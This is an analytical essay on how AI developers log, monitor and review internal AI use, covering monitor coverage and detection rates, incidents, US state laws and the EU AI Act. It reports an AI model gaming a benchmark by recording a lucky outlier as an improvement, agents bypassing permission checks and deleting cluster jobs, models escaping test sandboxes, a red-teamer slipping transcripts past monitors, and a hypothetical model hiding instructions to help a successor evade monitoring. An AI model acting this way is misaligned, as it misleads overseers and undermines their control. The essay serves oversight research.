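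Understanding the code isn't always enough either. In one example from the Mythos Preview system card, a user asked the model to make a program run faster. After optimising it, the model ran about 160 more experiments on identical code to get a lucky measurement. Its notes gave a stable median of about 7.58 microseconds, but it recorded an outlier of 7.473, only 1.4% lower, as a new best. A researcher who read only the code and the headline number would have believed in an improvement that wasn't there. Anthropic found the case by searching internal reports of problems with Claude, which would not include problems that nobody noticed.

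### Researchers who no longer read the code

Some researchers say they have largely stopped checking AI's work in detail. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI said in 2026 that he barely looks at raw code. Bodkin and colleagues quote him as adding, in the same statement, that human researchers are "losing the ability and the will" to take true ownership of research that models drive. The pseudonymous OpenAI researcher roon wrote that staff have little choice but to ask one copy of Astra, the company's model, to read what another copy produced. According to roon, people were still reading the code about one model generation earlier.

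OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, described a similar change to MIT Technology Review. According to a summary of the interview by the news site Hvylya, he said nobody "really edits code all the time anymore" because staff manage groups of Codex agents instead. Until recently, Pachocki had refused to use even autocomplete.

This is testimony from three people at one company, and they are not all describing the same thing. Someone who never edits code may still read every change before approving it. Their motives also differ. Selsam was writing a personal statement on the risks of AI, and Pachocki was talking to a journalist about a product his company sells. The general picture is more believable because a critic and an executive both describe people working less directly with the code, and it fits OpenAI's figure of about three agent-workdays for every human one. The testimony doesn't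 show how many researchers have stopped reading code, or whether they have stopped for safety-critical code as well as for throwaway scripts.

People can also report a habit more accurately than they can estimate how fast they would have worked without AI, so METR's 2025 trial gives little reason to doubt what Selsam says about his own reading.

None of the three was talking about logging, so OpenAI could still have a complete transcript of every session in which its researchers didn't read the code. But where a transcript is missing, asking the researcher won't recover much of what happened. One Anthropic employee, in a passage that Bodkin and colleagues also quote, describes days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

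## What developers record and review, and what has come to light

When a researcher can't say what an AI contributed to her work, her employer has to rely on stored transcripts and whatever process it has for reviewing them. Anthropic has published a fairly detailed account of its process, including several times the process failed.

### From transcript to escalation

AI developers check much of their internal agents' work only after it is done. GovAI, which researches AI governance, calls this offline monitoring, and Anthropic described its own version in an April 2026 risk update on Claude Mythos Preview. Suppose a researcher asks an agent to speed up a slow safety evaluation, and to do so the agent skips a fifth of the test cases without telling her.

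The company's systems first have to capture the transcript. If they don't, none of the later steps can happen.

Another AI model, the monitor, then reads some or all of the transcript and flags anything suspicious. Anthropic uses two kinds of monitor. One reads only what the agent wrote, including its reasoning, and the other also reads the prompts. The prompts matter in this example because dropping test cases looks harmless unless the monitor can see that the researcher never asked for it. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the blogger thezvi quotes the company's list of what the monitors look for, which includes serious violations of the user's intent, weakening security, sabotaging the task, making agents harder to observe, and deceiving the user, which ought to cover the skipped test cases.

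Monitors flag far more than people can read, so filters reduce the number of flags. In April, the monitor that reads prompts flagged about 1% of the ordinary internal traffic it checked, and the filters discarded 95% of those flags. Software then summarised the rest and picked out the most worrying cases. As a hypothetical example, if that monitor read a million exchanges in a week, it would flag 10,000, the filters would leave 500, and about 30 summaries would reach a researcher. Across both monitors, people at Anthropic review around 50 agent runs a week.

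The reviewers are specialists in AI control, which studies how to get safe work out of models that might not be trustworthy. A reviewer who sees the summary of the sped-up evaluation has to recognise that the agent was wrong to skip cases, which can sometimes be a sensible shortcut.

A reviewer may escalate a case. At Anthropic, people report strange behaviour on the internal Slack, and staff decide how much effort to spend investigating it. A major problem may get its own task force, while a rare failure with no clear path to a serious incident is less likely to get much attention. An investigation can lead the company to reverse the damage, search for similar actions elsewhere, and change its monitors or training. Anthropic hasn't evaluated how well these investigations work, and it warns that they may miss subtle misbehaviour when the evidence is ambiguous. They could easily miss an agent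 quietly skipping test cases, for example.

Some checks happen before an action takes effect. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic mentions software that can block the actions of its most autonomous agents, and automated review of infrastructure code before anyone merges it. thezvi takes the automated review to mean that people no longer do most of the company's code review, but the company could be using both automated and human review.

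### What Anthropic examines and what it only logs

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which the company published in August, covers events up to 15 July. The blog commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* sets out how much of each kind of internal traffic the monitors sampled:

| Internal use | What the monitor reads | Share examined |
|---|---|---|
| Output with written reasoning, from common agent tools | Output only | All |
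| Other output with written reasoning and signs of tool use | Output only | 5% |
| Steps by common coding agents that might have a real effect | Prompt and output | 25% |
| Other requests with signs of tool use | Prompt and output | 0.2% |
| Everything else | Prompt and output | 0.02%, not consistently |

Agents take many steps, so even a 25% sample is likely to include at least one step from a long session. If a session has ten steps of the relevant kind, the chance that the monitor examines at least one is about 94%. According to the commentary, roughly half of the text from agent tools passes through the prompt-reading monitor at some point.

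The lowest rates matter more for research done outside the standard tools. If a researcher's script sends a model 5,000 plain questions, at a rate of 0.02% the monitor examines one of them on average. It could detect that she had used a model, but it would have little chance of detecting that the model answered a particular kind of question badly.

These rates don't combine into a single coverage figure, because nobody outside Anthropic knows how much traffic falls into each row. They also apply only to "most internal users". Anthropic doesn't monitor some forms of non-coding use, though it says, in a passage quoted by thezvi, that "most of that unmonitored traffic is logged". Most of this use is therefore recorded but unexamined, and the rest is presumably unrecorded. This statement is about as close as a developer has come to saying how much internal use leaves no record, but it doesn't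 include a number.

Non-coding use could include much of the thinking in a research project, such as advice on which experiment to run first. thezvi also reads the report as excluding any step in which the model doesn't call a tool, on the theory that such a step can't be dangerous. That theory is reasonable if the worry is an agent damaging a server, but much less so if the worry is bad advice, because an assistant can talk a researcher out of the right experiment without calling a tool.

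Anthropic handles training and testing separately. According to the April update, it logs every reinforcement learning run and most evaluation runs. Training had its own monitors, but the offline monitors covered only a minority of what agents did in sandboxes, the sealed-off computing environments where training and tests take place.

In late August, Anthropic said it had extended offline monitoring to "most other forms of internal frontier agentic usage" and was building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. The August sampling rates are therefore probably lower than the current rates for its agents. The announcement was about agents, so monitoring of ordinary conversations with an assistant may have changed little.

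### Why the test results don't show how much monitoring catches

Anthropic and OpenAI test their monitors on transcripts containing the kinds of harmful actions that a misaligned model might take. In Anthropic's April results, the current version of the prompt-reading monitor flagged 100% of one set of artificial transcripts showing dangerous or scheming behaviour. The monitor that reads only output did worse on single pieces of artificial reasoning, flagging 72%. It sometimes missed cases in which the model considered doing something wrong and then decided against it.

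A METR staff member also spent three weeks trying to get harmful transcripts past the system. The current monitor largely stopped about three quarters of the strategies the tester devised by hand, but it caught almost none of the transcripts that used the best one. Anthropic said the exercise turned up new weaknesses, "none as severe as the ones we were already aware of". thezvi eventually decided that this is less comforting than it sounds, because it means the company already knew of worse ones.

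GovAI has a more basic complaint, which is that a monitor's flag is only one step on the way to a person noticing. Anthropic publishes how often monitors flag test transcripts but not how often those transcripts get through the later filters to a human reviewer. A hypothetical example shows how much this can matter. A company's agents misbehave in 1,000 sessions:

- Monitoring covers 95% of them, which leaves 950.
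- The monitor flags 80% of those, or 760.
- Half of the flagged sessions survive the filters, so 380 reach a person.
- Reviewers recognise 90% of these as serious, or 342.

The company catches 34% of the bad sessions. It could truthfully report 95% coverage and an 80% detection rate, and most readers would assume it caught about three quarters. Extending coverage to every session would raise the share it catches only to 36%. If the filters kept 90% of the bad sessions instead of half, the company would catch 62%.

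Evidence on how well real filters work is limited. For its April update, Anthropic inserted five transcripts from an internal exercise into a day's traffic, and four reached the end of the pipeline. With so small a sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 28% to over 99%. The company didn't run this test on the filters for its other monitor, and it regularly changed the filters without checking whether they had started to discard more real problems. By thezvi's account, the August report contains fuller results for the filters, so part of GovAI's complaint may be out of date. In those results, the filters reduced false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases they also discarded most of the genuine alarms.

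Reviewers may also recognise less than 90% of what they see. Anthropic found that people had dismissed some automated warnings about its reinforcement learning environments as false positives, and flawed environments stayed in training longer as a result. By spring 2026 the company was producing environments faster than its systems could vet them, and the people reviewing the warnings were falling behind. In April it froze changes to these environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them for various problems. This process checks training material rather than employees' sessions, but it depends on the same sort of human judgement, and it got worse as the volume of work rose.

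OpenAI's published evidence has a different weakness. According to GovAI, the company reports that its monitor flags every transcript that employees had independently flagged. If 200 sessions went wrong and employees noticed only the ten most blatant, a monitor that caught those ten and missed the other 190 would still have a perfect score on this measure.

GovAI's recommendations would supply most of the missing numbers. GovAI wants companies to report the fraction of model output they monitor for each type of deployment (95% in the example) and the time between an attack and its detection. Companies would also report the fraction of test transcripts the pipeline sends to human review (40%, since 80% are flagged and half of those are passed on) and the fraction of these that reviewers escalate (90%). GovAI asks companies to make their test transcripts resemble real attacks, because otherwise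 the review and escalation figures mean little. That may be the hardest request to satisfy, as nobody has a collection of real attacks to copy.

Anthropic already partly meets the first recommendation with its sampling rates, but it has a reason to be careful about going further. It acknowledges in its April update that its monitoring relies significantly on models lacking information about where the weaknesses are. It describes those weaknesses only in an unredacted version, so that future models don't encounter them in training or through a web search. Detailed coverage figures could reveal similar information. This objection is much weaker against publishing the share of test transcripts that reach a person, which measures how well the system works without revealing its specific weaknesses.

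Outside reviewers can sometimes see material that the public can't. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed the August report for METR. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither. But they worked only from the company's internal version of the report, and they call their review "relatively lightweight". Such a review can test the company's reasoning but can't establish whether the filters work.

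GovAI knows of no developer other than Anthropic and OpenAI that has published anything about its offline monitoring. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI may still review transcripts without publicly describing how, and xAI selected logging in the Future of Life Institute's July 2025 survey. Outsiders have no figures to estimate what these companies would catch.

### How many chances a monitor gets

Anthropic argues that even if monitoring misses individual sessions, a model that tried to cause harm once would probably try again, so the monitors would have more than one chance to catch it. With the 34% detection rate from the example, the chance of catching at least one attempt is 57% after two attempts and 72% after three. That could be enough to alert the company, at least where it can still undo the damage.

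The weak point is the claim that a model would probably try more than once. Anthropic considers a model that decides independently at each of many opportunities whether to attack. It says that even at the rate most likely to produce exactly one attack, the model is more likely than not to attack either never or at least twice. This is correct, but at that rate, which averages one attack, the chance of two or more is only 26%. The chances of none and of exactly one are each about 37%.

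But monitoring matters only when the model attacks, and at the ideal rate 58% of those cases involve a single attack. Repeated attacks become more likely than a single one only if the model attacks more than about 1.26 times on average. Anthropic rightly adds that a model is unlikely to hit the ideal rate exactly, but if it attacks less often, single attacks make up an even larger share of these cases. The argument works well for a model that misbehaves often, but such a model would also be the easiest to notice by other means.

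It also assumes that each attempt has a separate chance of being caught. If every attempt takes place where there is no monitoring, more attempts don't make detection more likely.

### Where the unexamined sessions are

Very high coverage can hide this problem. Suppose a company holds 10,000 sessions, 40 of which are bad. It examines 99% of the sessions and catches every bad one it examines. If the bad sessions are spread evenly, the 100 unexamined sessions will contain 0.4 of them on average, and the company will usually catch all 40. But if 20 of the bad sessions are among those 100, it will miss half. If its monitor, filters and reviewers also performed only as well as those in the earlier example, it would catch about seven of the 20 bad sessions it examined, or 18% of all 40.

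In its April update, Anthropic takes the optimistic view that its gaps in coverage act more like a modest, uniform loss of detection than like a hole that Mythos Preview would seek out. When it asked its models to guess the monitoring system's most important weaknesses, they didn't name the real ones. This is decent evidence about what those models would do on purpose, but bad sessions can also cluster in unexamined places by accident, for example because the people with unusual permissions also use unusual tools.

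*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes a case in which an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The company wasn't logging this employee's AI use, and the offline monitors didn't cover it. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started further agents without the usual permission checks, and these were also unmonitored. One of them deleted a large number of jobs running on the cluster.

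Anthropic found out because the jobs were gone. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but acknowledges that it can't confirm this because there is no monitoring record. It has since added controls that would very probably have blocked the agents. When the company published the report, monitoring still didn't cover all employees or all use of such clusters.

This is the clearest public case in which an employee at a frontier developer used AI for real work, the company kept no record, and something went wrong. A single case can't show how often such things happen. This one came to light only because deleted jobs are hard to overlook. If the agent had instead changed a few hundred lines of a training dataset, the cluster would have kept running, and the company might still not know.

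People may not hear about a problem even when a transcript exists. The April update describes two earlier incidents in which Mythos Preview inadvertently deleted large numbers of cluster jobs. The monitors flagged both exchanges, but the filters then dropped them, probably because they prioritize catastrophic risks. A person who later wanted to know what had happened could still read the transcripts.

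Records can also stop without anyone noticing. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a setting meant for internal use disabled safety filters on the platforms where outside contractors rate and converse with Anthropic's models. The setting also turned off the record of what the filters would have flagged. This lasted from May 2025 to April 2026 and affected about 50,000 people. They weren't Anthropic's researchers, but an internal log could fail in the same way. For those eleven months, the absence of flags couldn't show whether there had been misuse. Anthropic could still have a model review the raw transcripts it had retained. The model flagged 62, and Anthropic found no evidence of concerning misuse in them, leaving aside deliberate safety tests.

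### The promise of central records

In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals with target dates, Anthropic commits to moving toward an "eyes on everything" state for its internal AI development. By 1 January 2027, the company aims to have "comprehensive, centralized records" of all its critical AI development activities. AI would then analyse the records for security threats and for worrying behaviour by insiders, a term Anthropic uses for both people and AI systems. The goal was still open when the company updated the list on 19 October 2026.

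Much depends on what counts as "critical". Training runs and changes to security code surely do. It is less obvious whether a researcher's one-off analysis script does, or her conversation with an assistant about which result to believe.

The date could also slip. Anthropic says its roadmaps may change, and in May it postponed a security research goal from 15 May to 30 September to concentrate on other security work. A delay of a few months would matter more for "eyes on everything" than for most goals, because Anthropic thinks its systems could plausibly automate the work of large research teams, or dramatically accelerate it, as soon as early 2027, and it expects to have achieved the goal by then.

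In October, Anthropic reported that it had begun using one of the necessary tools, a signature attached to all the text its models generate internally, which lets it check that an output came from a particular model. The signatures should make it easier to check the stored transcripts against everything the models generated, but they don't preserve the text itself, and the system can't sign the output of a rival's assistant.

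Records of internal use are especially important in a model's first weeks. Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before the company announced it, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues. Under a goal retired in October and now listed in its *Previous goals*, Anthropic could, "and usually will", temporarily let employees use a new model before it had finished checking the model's alignment. Anthropic now also conducts a formal review before internal deployment. thezvi welcomes this review but notes that it is much shorter than the full assessment, consists mainly of discussions among key people, and relies largely on evidence from earlier versions of the model.

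This order of events makes employees part of the test. Models sometimes recognise that they are being evaluated and may behave better because of it. The April update describes evidence from real use by Anthropic's own staff as the company's "primary mitigation" for this problem. Any early use that the company doesn't record or examine is therefore missing from its safety evidence. That gap matters because unexamined use can be quite different from the rest, as the case of the employee with the sensitive cluster shows.

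### Incidents that surfaced during tests

In 2026, models from several developers entered outside computer systems during evaluation runs. Anthropic's models, for instance, were running without the cybersecurity safeguards they have in everyday use, and no researcher was working alongside them who might have noticed something odd. However, developers usually keep the transcripts of tests, so these incidents are not evidence of how much everyday use goes unrecorded. They do help show how long a problem can sit in a company's records before somebody finds it.

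Anthropic began searching transcripts for incidents in July, after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a sealed test environment. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic explains that it scanned about 141,000 transcripts from cybersecurity tests in which it thought Claude might have had internet access. It found three incidents, which it announced on 30 July. All the transcripts had already been available, but according to Anthropic's account of its security changes, the company had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of its evaluation transcripts, and only after the fact.

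In the first scan, Anthropic used an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts quickly, and the agent missed a set that also involved internet access. Staff found the set in August while collecting material to share with METR, an outside reviewer. It contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The record of that incident had gone unread for about seven months.

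Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from reinforcement learning and from evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity. A first pass picked out 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, with traces of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. This is fairly reassuring about the period it covers, but a search for internet access would not detect problems such as a falsified result or a flaw in a dataset.

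The search also shows that a company can examine an enormous archive once it knows what to look for. A reason to look and a reliable list of existing transcripts had been missing. The central records that Anthropic has promised would help with the list.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, took much less time. It ran one challenge 122 times between 25 and 28 July, mostly to see what models could do with internet access that it had deliberately given them. In ten of the runs, models acted against real targets on the live internet. The institute reported the incident on 4 August, a week after the last run. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, published in the middle of that month, the company's model Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, but Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts. The institute held the records, so Anthropic had to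 wait for them.

Since the incidents, Anthropic has added software to its own tests that monitors for escape attempts and unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. This reduces the delay in discovering such behavior from months to almost nothing, but only in those tests.

In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, US Rep. Casar cites a report in which OpenAI acknowledges that an internal team had observed unauthorised communication by its models as early as late May. Nobody escalated its significance, so the process failed at its last step, after a person had already seen the activity. Casar also asks Anthropic for a second time whether anyone there had noticed unusual activity in the test environments before 23 July, such as unexpected network traffic. Anthropic's first reply had not addressed the question.

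## What the law requires developers to report about internal use

Casar asked Anthropic for information by letter, but three American states require developers to report some information about internal use. None of these states requires a developer to log how its employees use AI or to disclose how much of that use it monitors.

The first of these laws was the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

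New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). MLex's *New York expands requirements of state's AI transparency law* (2026) identifies the bill as S 8828, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). The bill replaced the 2025 text with a new one, much of it identical to California's law, so older summaries of the RAISE Act can be misleading.

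Illinois followed in July 2026 with the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which goes further than the other two laws by requiring an independent audit every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit duties begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

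The most relevant EU document is the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which sets out how companies that sign it can comply with the AI Act. According to *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026), it is an open question whether the Act covers internal use at all.

| Regime | Companies covered | What triggers a report on internal use | Who receives it | Logs or coverage figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
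| California | Developers of very large models with revenue above $500 million | Any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months | Office of Emergency Services | Not required |
| New York | The same, if the model is developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state | The same | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Not required |
| Illinois | The same as California | The same | The state's emergency management agency | Not required |
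| EU Code of Practice | Signatories whose models pose "systemic risk" | Placing a model on the market, then material changes to it | European regulators | None in the measures that Pistillo or Kwon and Casper describe |

### Assessing risk without keeping records

A company can assess a risk without recording the activity that creates it. Suppose a developer's safety team tests its best model, interviews ten research managers and concludes that internal use is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The team can write up its assessment and send the state a summary even if the company has kept no transcripts. A developer could also store every transcript for years without assessing any risk.

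The state laws require each large developer to publish a framework that describes how it assesses and handles catastrophic risk, including risk from internal use and the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. A company can hardly manage that last risk without some monitoring, so the laws give developers a reason to keep records. But each company decides which records to keep, for how long, and who reads them.

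These laws also define "catastrophic" narrowly. It covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. Most of the research errors that a transcript would help to trace, such as a flawed dataset that makes the next model flatter its users, fall well short of this definition.

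The laws also exclude models below the computing threshold. They define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. If a developer trains a much smaller model from scratch to label its data, the laws don't cover that model, however heavily researchers rely on it. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update this definition.

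A developer can still create a logging duty for itself. Under SB 53, a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If a developer promised in its framework to log every agent session, leaving some unlogged could be a violation. That risk gives a cautious legal department a good reason to keep the wording vague. The developer could also drop the promise later if it published the new framework and a justification within 30 days. The maximum penalty per violation is small, though, at 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company just over the revenue threshold.

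The state laws do require developers to keep some documents. When a developer redacts something from a document it has to publish, it must keep the redacted information for five years. In Illinois, it must also keep the full audit report for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years. These rules don't cover the transcripts that staff may have drawn on to write the redacted passages.

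### What the states receive

Every three months, a large developer in California must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. It can choose another reasonable schedule if it informs the office in writing. In New York, the state has to agree to a different schedule, and the Illinois act also mentions the agency's agreement.

This duty applies only if the company has made an assessment, although the word "any" seems to make it broad. A company that made none that quarter has nothing to summarise, but it may have broken a promise in its framework to make one.

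The summaries cover a developer's use of "its frontier models", whether or not the public can also use them, so a developer must still report its use of a model after releasing it. But the phrase leaves out rivals' models. When Google's engineers use Claude to work on Gemini, Google does not have to include that use in its summary.

The public doesn't see the summaries, because all three states exempt them from freedom of information requests. California will publish yearly figures on safety incidents from 2027, but no comparable figures on internal use. New York's office may pass the summaries to other government bodies. SB 53 expressly allows California officials to pass on incident reports and reports from employees, but has no such provision for the summaries.

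Incidents have tighter deadlines. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in New York and Illinois. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The developer has to indicate on the report form whether the incident involved internal use.

Most incidents must be reported only if someone has been hurt or a catastrophic risk has caused harm. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. An unmonitored agent at Anthropic deleted other people's jobs on a computing cluster. The company would almost certainly have had no duty to report this under this definition, because nobody was injured and Anthropic believes the agent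 made a mistake.

The deadlines also start only when the company finds out about an incident. In California, the 15 days run from its discovery. In New York and Illinois, the 72 hours can start as soon as the developer has enough information to reasonably believe one has occurred. A developer that keeps no transcripts may therefore never have anything to report, even if examining them would have revealed a deceptive model that it had to report within days. Although the laws aren't meant to reward ignorance, a company worried mainly about its legal exposure could see this as a reason not to keep transcripts.

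### Registration, new rules and audits

New York and Illinois also require large developers to register with the state. A registration lists the company's names, offices, main owners and contacts, but not its internal models or what its staff do with them.

The rulemaking power of New York's office could matter more. The office can make rules to implement the RAISE Act and consider additional reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. It could plausibly use this power to ask developers what share of internal use they monitor, without a new law. A requirement to keep every transcript would be harder to justify under a clause about reporting and publication.

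Of the three laws, only the Illinois act requires an outside audit. From 2028, the auditor must have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the job and must assess the developer's internal controls in detail. The developer then publishes a redacted version of the report. If the developer promised in its framework to log agent sessions, the auditor could ask for the logs and compare them with the computing records, but if it promised only to "take appropriate steps", the auditor would have little to check. The auditor assesses compliance with the act, not the quality of the company's monitoring.

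### Whether the EU's AI Act covers internal use

The AI Act doesn't clearly state whether it covers internal deployment, so the answer depends on how one reads its definitions together. The Act applies to companies that put an AI system into service in the EU, which includes supplying the system for their "own use". Pistillo argues that giving an internal system to staff in a developer's EU offices could count. The Act can also apply when people in the EU use the output of a system located elsewhere. For example, an American developer might have an internal system run experiments in California and send the results to its researchers in Paris.

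The Act less clearly covers internal use of general-purpose models, because it applies to a model only once a company places it on the market. Recital 97, part of the explanatory text at the front of the Act, treats a model as placed on the market once its developer has built it into a system of its own and put that system into service. Pistillo thinks this would cover most internal deployment at frontier companies, since a model needs tools and permissions to be much use in research.

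But developers can cite the same recital in their defence. It excludes models used before release solely for research, development and prototyping. It also lifts the obligations when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that aren't essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. A developer could describe an internal research assistant in either way. Either description is less convincing for a model that writes training data for the next commercial product, because the product depends on that data.

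The Act's research exemption, in Article 2(6), excludes AI developed and put into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. On Pistillo's narrow reading, a model is not exempt if staff also use it to draft contracts or the company intends to sell it, because it then has more than one purpose. A recital also confirms that other AI systems remain covered even if people use them for research.

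A model built only to do AI research is a harder case, because the Act contrasts scientific research with "product-oriented" research but doesn't define "scientific". Pistillo looks for the boundary in the EU's rules on chemicals, which count research as scientific if it takes place under controlled conditions and uses less than a tonne of a substance a year. They treat developing a product or scaling up its production separately. By analogy, training a deliberately deceptive model to study it would be scientific, while improving the pipeline for the company's next model would be product-oriented.

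The distinction makes sense, but nobody has worked out what the equivalent of a tonne would be for AI research. Pistillo notes that other scholars have drawn parallels with EU data protection law, which interprets scientific research broadly to include technological development and privately funded work. A court that preferred that comparison could exempt much more of what AI developers do.

Article 2(8) separately excludes research, testing and development before a system enters service. Pistillo says this exclusion arguably ends when internal deployment begins. Kwon and Casper agree, but this adds little support because they rely on an earlier version of Pistillo's analysis. They also acknowledge that the key boundaries are untested.

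If the Act does apply, the Code of Practice comes closer than the state laws to requiring developers to report how AI contributes to research. A signatory's Model Report must describe how people have used the model, including in "the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models". It must also outline how the company intends to develop the model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI. A sentence such as "we use the model to write and filter training data" might satisfy much of this, but regulators would learn only that the practice exists, not how much of it anyone monitors.

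The deadline for the detailed Model Report is also unclear. Kwon and Casper say the report is due only when a model goes on the market, so for purely internal systems, regulators mainly receive the company's general safety framework. But they also accept that building a model into an internal system can count as placing it on the market. If so, the report should arguably be due then, months before the public hears of the model.

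### Gaps in scope, timing and information

Kwon and Casper group the weaknesses of these regimes into gaps in scope, timing and information. They wrote in January 2026, before New York's final amendments and the Illinois act, but most of their criticisms still apply.

Kwon and Casper's main complaint about the scope of the state laws is that nobody has defined "extensively". A developer has to describe in its framework how it reviews risks before deciding to use a model "extensively internally", and a company could keep calling its use experimental while hundreds of researchers come to depend on the model. This loophole is real but smaller than they suggest, because the word appears only in the clause about that decision. The duties to manage risk from internal use and to send summaries of any assessments apply to internal use of any extent.

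New York's geographic limit could matter more for unreleased models. A model that customers use in New York is plainly operating there, but if a company trains a model in Texas and only its San Francisco staff use it, that model may not be operating in New York.

The timing gap exists because internal systems change continuously. In Kwon and Casper's example, a company assesses a system in January. Every day in February, it fine-tunes the system, connects it to new tools and builds it into other work. By March the system may be able to do much more, but the company may have judged each change too small to require a new disclosure. To address this, the EU Code makes events such as access to additional tools a reason to update the Model Report, but the company still decides whether the system's capabilities have changed materially.

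The information gap is the most serious because outsiders see little of internal use, so regulators depend on what developers tell them. Regulators receive summaries without the underlying data and cannot independently check them. The Illinois audits should narrow this gap from 2028, but only by checking whether developers do what they have promised.

Whistleblowers can disclose some of what developers don't have to report. California's SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents when they report serious dangers or violations, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal channel. An ordinary researcher who notices that her team keeps no logs would usually have to rely on California's general whistleblower law instead. The Kwon and Casper analysis finds no equivalent protections in the RAISE Act, while Illinois has adopted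 provisions close to California's.

A federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would give regulators much better access. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced it in September 2025. It would let the Department of Energy request a developer's code, training data and model weights. But it would enforce this by barring companies from releasing models that don't comply, which wouldn't deter a company that plans to keep its model internal. Kwon and Casper also point out that officials would first have to know that the model exists.

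Federal action could also weaken the state laws. President Trump signed an executive order targeting state AI regulation a few days before Hochul signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025, according to the National Law Review. New York still finalised its law after the order, and Illinois still passed one. But SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, so Congress could still remove its requirements.

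### A local script that changes training data

To improve a training set of 50,000 documents, a researcher in San Francisco might write a script on her own machine that sends 2,000 of them to an unreleased frontier model for rewriting. The script would overwrite the originals, and she would delete it when it finished. The company would keep no transcript and would train its next model on the altered data.

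Under SB 53, the researcher and her employer have no duty to record any of this. The company's framework has to describe how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, and its next summary has to cover any assessment of that risk. The assessment might cover staff use of the model to rewrite training data, but it is very unlikely to include her 2,000 documents, and it can't if she is the only one who knows about them.

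If the company's framework promised to log all use of unreleased models, the missing transcript could be a violation, and California's attorney general could seek a penalty. But someone would first have to discover that the session took place. From 2028, an Illinois auditor might find the discrepancy by comparing the model's computing records with the stored transcripts, but not by reading only the company's policies.

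Suppose instead that the model slipped instructions into the documents to help its successor evade monitoring. This could be a critical safety incident even before anyone was hurt, if it showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The company would have 15 days to report it in California, and 72 hours in New York and Illinois once their laws apply. But the company might not discover the instructions until the successor misbehaved, perhaps a year later. Without a transcript or the original documents, it might be unable to tell whether the model added them on its own or the researcher asked for them.

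If she worked in Paris, the AI Act might also apply. Her script reads files, sends them to a model and writes back the results, so a regulator could argue that the company had put an AI system into service for its own use. Her job title wouldn't qualify the work for the research exemption, because the company built the model for many purposes and she was using it to improve a product. Even then, the Model Report would probably need only a general description of how staff use the model to prepare training data. Neither Pistillo nor Kwon and Casper identify anything in the Code that would require the company to keep her prompts or the 2,000 original documents.

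## Proposals for recording, checking and reporting internal use

No current law clearly requires a company to keep the prompts a researcher uses to have a model rewrite training data. Several groups want developers to record, check or report more than the law requires. Adler asks companies to log all internal use of frontier models, and GovAI asks them to publish how much of their models' output they monitor. Other proposals cover different information, and most would reveal unrecorded use only indirectly.

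| Proposal | What it could reveal about unrecorded use | Who would see the results | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metrics (Chan and colleagues) | Time spent with assistants that leave no company transcript | The company, and governments for some figures | Staff privacy |
| Regular disclosures (Charnock and colleagues) | Whether the company logs use, but not how much it misses | The public in summary, evaluators and regulators in detail | Trade secrets, reputation |
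| Risk reports (Delaney and colleagues) | Gaps in logging that weaken the argument for safety | Regulators, and the public in part | Repeated testing and writing |
| Comprehension audits (Bodkin and colleagues) | Work that nobody can explain, with or without a transcript | Auditors, managers and the team | Slower research |
| Internal audit | Sessions missing from the company's records | Managers | Weak independence |
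| Embedded evaluators | The same, if they look for it | Evaluators, and the public after redactions | Outsiders' access to secrets |

### Five metrics for AI research

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics to track how far AI has automated AI research and how this affects progress and oversight. Five could help show where AI's work is not recorded or checked.

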